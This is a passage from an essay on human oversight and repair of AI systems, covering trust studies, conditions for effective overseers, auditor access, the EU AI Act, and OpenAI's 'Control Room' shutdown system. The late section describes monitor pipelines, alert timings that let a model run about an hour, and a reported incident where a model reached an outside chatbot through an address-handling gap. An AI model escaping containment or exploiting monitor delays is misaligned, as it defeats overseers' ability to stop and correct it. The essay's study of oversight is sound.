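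People who could adjust the forecasts also made better predictions than those who couldn't, because more of them used the model. They were right to use it because it was accurate, not because they could adjust it. In a third study, with 818 people, those who could adjust the forecasts were more likely to believe that the model was better than they were, although everyone had the same model. A company could exploit this to win users' trust by giving them a control that has little effect.

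The participants could only override single forecasts, not repair the model. The study therefore doesn't show how people respond to being able to repair a model, but it suggests that their trust may not depend much on how much they can repair.

### Seeing inside a model can make errors harder to catch

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether an explanation helps people follow a model when it is right and correct it when it is wrong, in four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York. Most had help from a model that used either two or eight features of each apartment, and they saw either how it calculated the price or only the result. All the versions gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from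 how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the inside of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the results of the eight-feature model, even though following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see this calculation corrected the price less than people who could not. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, gave the same result.

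This probably happened because the extra information distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave some participants a note that pointed out unusual apartments, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. People also corrected the mistakes better in the third experiment, where they made their own estimate before seeing the model. Both remedies are simple and help people notice that something is wrong, the first step of any repair, without explaining the model.

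### Learning whether the AI was right

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, compared explanations of an AI's predictions with feedback on the actual outcomes. In two experiments, 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They then saw the prediction of an AI that was right about 79% of the time, and could revise their own. Some participants also got an explanation of what the AI relied on, either in general or for that couple. Some were told the actual outcome after each prediction, and some got both or neither.

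The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI's prediction:

weight of advice = (first prediction − final prediction) / (first prediction − AI's prediction)

Someone who first estimated 40%, saw the AI's estimate of 80% and changed to 60% would score (40 − 60) / (40 − 80) = 0.5. A score above 1 means the person moved past the AI's estimate, and a score below 0 means the person moved away from it.

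Learning the results raised this measure by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had a smaller effect that was not robust. Durán might welcome this, since people responded more to evidence of reliability than to an account of the AI's reasoning. But they didn't use the evidence very well. Learning the results reduced their errors slightly in one experiment and not detectably in the other. It also made their responses to the AI more extreme. They went further than the AI in 21.3% of cases, up from 8.5%, and moved away from it in 6.6%, up from 3.2%. People who followed the AI and found that it had made their prediction worse often went against its next piece of advice. A dozen results are far too few to judge an AI that is right four times out of five, so a single failure should have changed their behaviour very little.

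The same approach could test whether the ability to repair produces warranted trust. Researchers would let all participants report an AI's mistakes through the same form. They would correct the fault behind each report for one group and only send a thank-you message to the other. If both groups continued to rely on the AI equally, their trust would be coming from the form rather than the repairs.

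## Human oversight: who can diagnose and intervene

A patient who trusts a hospital because it checks its classifier is relying on the people who do the checking. The term for this work in laws and company policies is human oversight. Whether someone who watches an AI system can stop its mistakes depends on what they know, what they can change, and whether they are still paying attention, but lawmakers and companies often assume that watching is enough.

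### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
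- **Self-control:** she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** she means to reduce risks, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

Suppose a radiologist has to catch the fracture classifier's mistakes. She lacks causal power if the hospital's software sends patients home before anyone reads her objections. Objecting is then what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a choice that only seems to have an effect. If her objections count but she sees only the words "no fracture", not the X-ray, she lacks epistemic access. If she has the X-rays too but is reviewing her three-hundredth at the end of a night shift, she may be unable to concentrate, however hard she tries. And if she has to write a report every time she overrules the classifier, she may let a doubtful case go because she wants to get home.

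An explanation of the classifier's answer could help her only in the second case. Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder overseers, and link methods that make a system more understandable to epistemic access alone. Training can help with all four conditions. A little arithmetic shows how much the other three matter. If the radiologist meets each condition in 90% of cases, independently of the others, she meets all four in

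0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

or about two thirds of cases. A perfect explanation that raised epistemic access to 100% would only bring this to 0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

The first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility in the account that Sterz and colleagues adopt. If that account is right, a hospital that gives its radiologist no working override can't fairly blame her for the fractures the AI system misses.

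Diagnosis roughly corresponds to epistemic access, and intervention to causal power. Permission, which Bau listed separately, affects causal power, since an override that nobody acts on has no effect. But an overseer doesn't need to repair anything herself. For a program that recommends university applicants, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough if the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider. An overseer can therefore be effective even when the system is barely accessible to her, as long as somebody else acts on her reports.

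### Who can see and change what

The people around an AI system differ greatly in what they can see and change. The table describes the usual situation for a system that its developer keeps on its own computers:

| | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, activations, training data and test results, but often not what happens to the people affected | Everything, including the weights |
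| Organisation that deploys the system | Outputs, its own records of how cases turned out, and the developer's documentation | Instructions, outside rules, and whether to use the system at all |
| User | Single outputs and the case in front of them | Their own input, and whether to accept an output |
| Affected person | The decision, and the facts of their own life | Almost nothing directly, though they can challenge the decision |
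| Outside auditor | Whatever the developer or the law lets them see | Usually nothing, though they can publish or report what they find |

The people best placed to notice a failure are mostly at the bottom of this table, while those who could repair it are at the top. Someone refused a loan may know at once that the bank has confused her with another person, but not whether the cause was a typing error or a fault in the program. The developer could find the cause but may never hear about the mistake.

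A deploying organisation can gain more access by downloading a model whose weights are public. It can then steer, edit or retrain the model if it has the staff and hardware. It usually still lacks the training data, where spurious signals most often originate.

### How much access does an auditor need?

An outside auditor's access is a matter for negotiation or law, so it makes sense to ask how much is enough. Stephen Casper and colleagues (2024) answer in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that sending a model inputs and reading its outputs is too little. They distinguish four kinds of access:

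- Black-box access covers outputs only.
- Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words or some of the activations.
- White-box access covers everything inside the model, including the weights, and lets auditors train it further.
- Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documentation and results of internal tests.

Their argument is partly that white-box access makes the search for failures far more efficient. Auditors who see only outputs can discover only what their own test inputs reveal, and the number of possible inputs is practically unlimited. Suppose an auditor wants to know which small changes to an image would make a classifier miss a fracture. With outputs alone, she can change one pixel at a time and see how the probability changes, which takes about a million queries for a million-pixel image. With the weights, she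 can calculate the effect of every pixel in a single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses for the weights. Auditors can also train a copy of a language model a little further to see whether it still has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use.

Casper and colleagues also argue that black-box tests give little help with correcting a known failure. An auditor might find that the classifier misses fractures at one hospital, but the developer would learn much more about what to change by counting the tagged images in the training data. For this fault, outside-the-box access would be more useful than access to the weights.

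The auditing games offer some support. In the game by Marks and colleagues, only one team failed to find the model's hidden objective, and it was the only team limited to querying the model. That team had neither the weights nor the training data, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered, and one team is very little evidence. AuditBench's results are more mixed. Its most useful tools didn't require access to activations, but many companies' chat services don't offer those tools. It may therefore be worth asking first for more flexible ways to query a model, and for its data, though better tools for examining a model's internals could change this.

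Developers can object that anyone who has the weights could copy or leak them. Casper and colleagues suggest binding auditors by contract and letting them work either on the developer's premises or through an interface that runs their calculations without handing over the weights. These arrangements still leave the repair to the developer, so auditors need to keep their access after delivering their report to check whether the repair worked.

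### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts several of these abilities into law for what it calls high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. The provider is the company that puts a system on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. These are the most relevant duties:

| Article | Duty | Ability it concerns |
|---|---|---|
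| 13 | The provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly, and must supply instructions | Understanding |
| 14 | The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Understanding, overriding and stopping |
| 20 | The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that doesn't conform to the Act | Repair, as one option |
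| 26 | The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must suspend the system's use if it presents a serious risk | Understanding and stopping |
| 86 | The deployer must explain certain harmful decisions to the people affected | Understanding |

Article 14 is the most detailed about overseers. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

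Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in this list but criticise how uneven it is. Its requirements range from something as concrete as a stop button to something as vague as an understanding of limitations. The article names one psychological bias but omits others, as well as tiredness and boredom. It mentions the system's output but not its input, although an overseer who doesn't know the input may be unable to recognise a mistake. The list also barely addresses an overseer's intentions, which are hard to regulate.

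Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. An applicant could use the explanation to challenge a refusal, but the article gives her no power over the system.

These provisions don't require overseers to be able to repair a system. Article 20 comes closest, but a provider who can't repair its system can comply by withdrawing it. The Act also discourages deployers from attempting repairs, because under Article 25 anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. There are good reasons for this. A hospital that retrains a classifier on its own may introduce faults that nobody checks for, and withdrawing a dangerous system protects people as well as repairing it does. But the law then depends on people who notice failures reporting them to a provider that is able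 and willing to act.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. Amendments in 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13, 14, 20 and 26. These requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's own list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts. Article 86 is in a part of the Act that began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the postponement does not seem to cover it. But it concerns only decisions based on listed high-risk systems, which the postponed part defines, so it may have little effect before December 2027.

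### Do overseers catch mistakes?

Laws that require human oversight assume that people can provide it. In a 2022 review, Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He found that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight, and warned that a human overseer can make a faulty system look legitimate. Green wants institutions to show evidence that people can oversee a particular system before relying on them to do so.

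Oversight can do harm as well as fail to help. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong with probability q. An overseer reverses a share c of its wrong answers, but also a share w of its right ones. The final error rate is

q(1 − c) + (1 − q)w

so the overseer improves on the system only if qc is greater than (1 − q)w. Take a classifier that is wrong in 1% of 10,000 cases, and a radiologist who catches 80% of its errors and wrongly overrules 5% of its correct answers. She corrects 80 of the 100 errors but adds 495 new ones. To do any good, she would have to overrule fewer than about 0.8% of the correct answers. The better a system is, the harder it becomes to improve on it by checking its outputs.

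Several experiments discussed in Buijsman's *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) suggest that people often get this balance wrong. In a 2023 study by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then could revise their answers after seeing those of an AI that was right 86% of the time. People without the AI were right in 55.5% of cases and people with it in 53.9%. Buijsman attributes this result to participants keeping their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI.

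That can't be the whole explanation. With two possible answers, either the participant or the AI is right in every disagreement, so someone who always switched to the AI's answer would gain the full difference in accuracy, 86 − 55.5 = 30.5 percentage points. Someone who switched at random in 28% of disagreements would still gain 0.28 × 30.5 ≈ 8.5 points. The participants gained nothing, so they must have tended to switch in the wrong cases, or the group with the AI was worse at the task to begin with.

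Some people who oversee an AI check its output too little. In a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of an AI. Those whose AI was right 85% of the time did worse than those whose AI was right 75% of the time, because they spent less time on each candidate and made less effort. Experience helped recruiters with the weaker AI but hurt those with the better one. Training does not always help either. In a 2023 study of 758 consultants, those who used GPT-4 for a business problem it was poorly suited to gave answers 23% worse than those of consultants who worked without it. The drop was 16% for those without training and 29% for those who had taken a short course on using GPT-4 for such tasks.

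Warning people that a model is often wrong has little effect on how often they agree with it. Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

People do sometimes catch an algorithm's errors. In 2020 De-Arteaga and colleagues studied call workers who screened reports of child maltreatment with the help of a risk score. A technical fault had produced some wrong scores, and the workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. They had other information about each family and knew the work well, unlike most participants in online experiments. The design of the task can also make oversight easier. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that return a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with, say, 95% probability. If the set has a single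 answer, the system decides by itself; otherwise a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, restricting the person's choice in this way has made the joint decisions more accurate.

People may also dislike checking outputs so much that they do it badly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked computer scientists and psychologists to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. The participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for points the AI had wrongly awarded, using what they had learned about its strengths and weaknesses, or to concentrate on borderline cases. Some chose tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, though these are unlikely to contain most of the mistakes.

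These workshops were small, focused on people's experience, and used an artificial time limit, but the participants' preferred strategy amounts to diagnosis. Someone who knows that the AI gives too much credit for long answers can check those answers first and report a pattern that a developer could correct.

### Should people only check outputs?

Buijsman concludes from the experiments that accuracy alone doesn't justify using an AI system. He is replying to philosophers such as Durán and London, who hold that a sufficiently reliable system needs no explanation, and he argues mostly on their terms. If outcomes are what matters, we have to look at the final decisions, which people and AI systems make together. People who see only an output and an accuracy figure often rely on the system too much or too little, so a more accurate AI may not lead to better decisions. Institutions also improve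 their decisions by hearing complaints and finding out what went wrong, which is harder if nobody knows the reasons for a decision.

He adds arguments that don't depend on outcomes. People need reasons in order to plan their lives, speak up for their interests and hold the powerful to account.

Explanations have not clearly solved the problem of reliance. Buijsman acknowledges that in most studies, counterfactuals and scores for input features made little or no difference to people's performance. He points out that participants also became no better at predicting what the AI would do, and infers that the methods had not really explained the AI. This is plausible, but it makes it hard to test his claim that real explanations would help. The best evidence for that claim comes from a few studies, including de Jong and colleagues (2025), in which explanations designed to make answers easy to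 check reduced overreliance and improved performance.

Explanations would not guarantee repairs. Buijsman hopes they would allow more targeted repairs, but concedes this may be wishful thinking, because developers have few ways to change a network's behaviour apart from retraining it.

He therefore doesn't ask for a ban on opaque systems. He wants organisations to avoid systems whose output is much the same as the final decision, where the person's only job is to accept or correct it. Three examples show what he prefers. One AI suggests tests that would reduce a doctor's uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis, but doesn't diagnose it. The doctor can then use the test results to explain the diagnosis. At a health insurer, a program pays out claims with a high enough score, and an employee examines all the others without its help. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening by Dembrower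 and colleagues (2023), a radiologist and an AI read each mammogram independently, and the patient had further tests if either of them flagged it as suspicious.

The last example shows why independence matters. Imagine that the radiologist and the AI each miss 20% of cancers. If the radiologist accepts the AI's answers, together they also miss 20%. If they read the images separately and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. In practice the figure would be higher, since a faint tumour is hard for both to detect. False alarms also add up. If each wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients, together they wrongly flag up to 10%.

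Independent readings also help people find faults in the AI. When further tests confirm a cancer that only the radiologist flagged, the hospital has a record of the AI's miss. After a year, it can check whether these misses have something in common, such as a particular machine. If the radiologist had seen the AI's answer first, they might have agreed with it, and the hospital would have no record of the miss.

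The sepsis example is less reassuring. If the AI fails to suggest the right test, the doctor sees an incomplete list rather than a wrong answer to object to. The arrangement relies on doctors who could have thought of the test themselves, as Buijsman notes, and they may lose this skill if the list is usually good. He also accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, there is no objection to it on grounds of outcomes. Organisations can therefore test different arrangements instead of assuming that one is best.

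### Stopping a model at the frontier

Nobody can read everything that a large developer's models do in training, so OpenAI uses other models for most of the monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, its system for stopping research jobs takes up to 35 seconds once the decision to stop has been made, which excludes the time needed to reach that decision.

Before this, simple classifiers monitor a model by reading its activations at every word or part of a word it produces, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. Serious cases go to human teams. Basu and colleagues suggested something similar on a far smaller scale, with a probe running alongside a medical model as an alarm.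 OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. Its teams then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a model can keep running for about an hour before anyone has to stop it.

In September 2026, a training run continued for about two and a half hours after the model had reached an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but there was confusion about whether to stop the run. The reviewer had a way to end the run, but there was no clear decision to do so. A faster switch would therefore have saved very little time unless the monitor had used it without waiting for a person.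 Control Room lets the monitor do this in severe cases.

The intentions of the people overseeing a model also matter. Stricter security has already caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research, and a researcher whose experiment is about to be stopped has an obvious interest in treating the alert as a false alarm. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict. OpenAI has reduced it somewhat by taking the switch out of the researchers' code and by sending serious alerts to its safety and security teams as well as research teams. It also continually searches for model software that someone has started without Control Room, accidentally or deliberately. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee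 them.

All these bodies belong to OpenAI or its foundation, and the figures come from the company. Control Room covers only research. Raj reports that OpenAI already has other ways to take down its public models, but Diario TI points out that the company doesn't say how long that takes.

Stopping a run gives people time to diagnose and repair a fault. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. The model had got out through a gap in how internet addresses were handled. OpenAI could close such a gap by ordinary debugging, without knowing why the model had looked for a way out.

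### When a developer's access is itself a risk

A customer may see a developer's access to its own model as a security risk. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use the company's model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a US federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer recounts in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

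The ruling may not be final. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, according to The Next Web.

The argument about influence has some force, because a developer that can correct a model after delivery can also change it in ways the customer doesn't want, or withhold a correction. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the government accepted that Anthropic had causal power but doubted that its intentions were fitting. Anthropic could say the same of a government that wants no restrictions. The four conditions don't specify who decides which intentions are fitting.

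A customer could avoid the risk by keeping a fixed copy of a model on its own computers, but then it would also have to find and repair the model's faults, probably without the training data or the people who built it. A less drastic solution is for the customer to test the developer's proposed changes before they take effect. Ordinary software has the same problem. CrowdStrike could protect millions of computers from a new attack within minutes because it could update them all remotely, and its faulty update reached them in the same way. Afterwards it promised customers more control over when such updates reach their machines. Delaying an update lowers the risk from a faulty one but also delays repairs.
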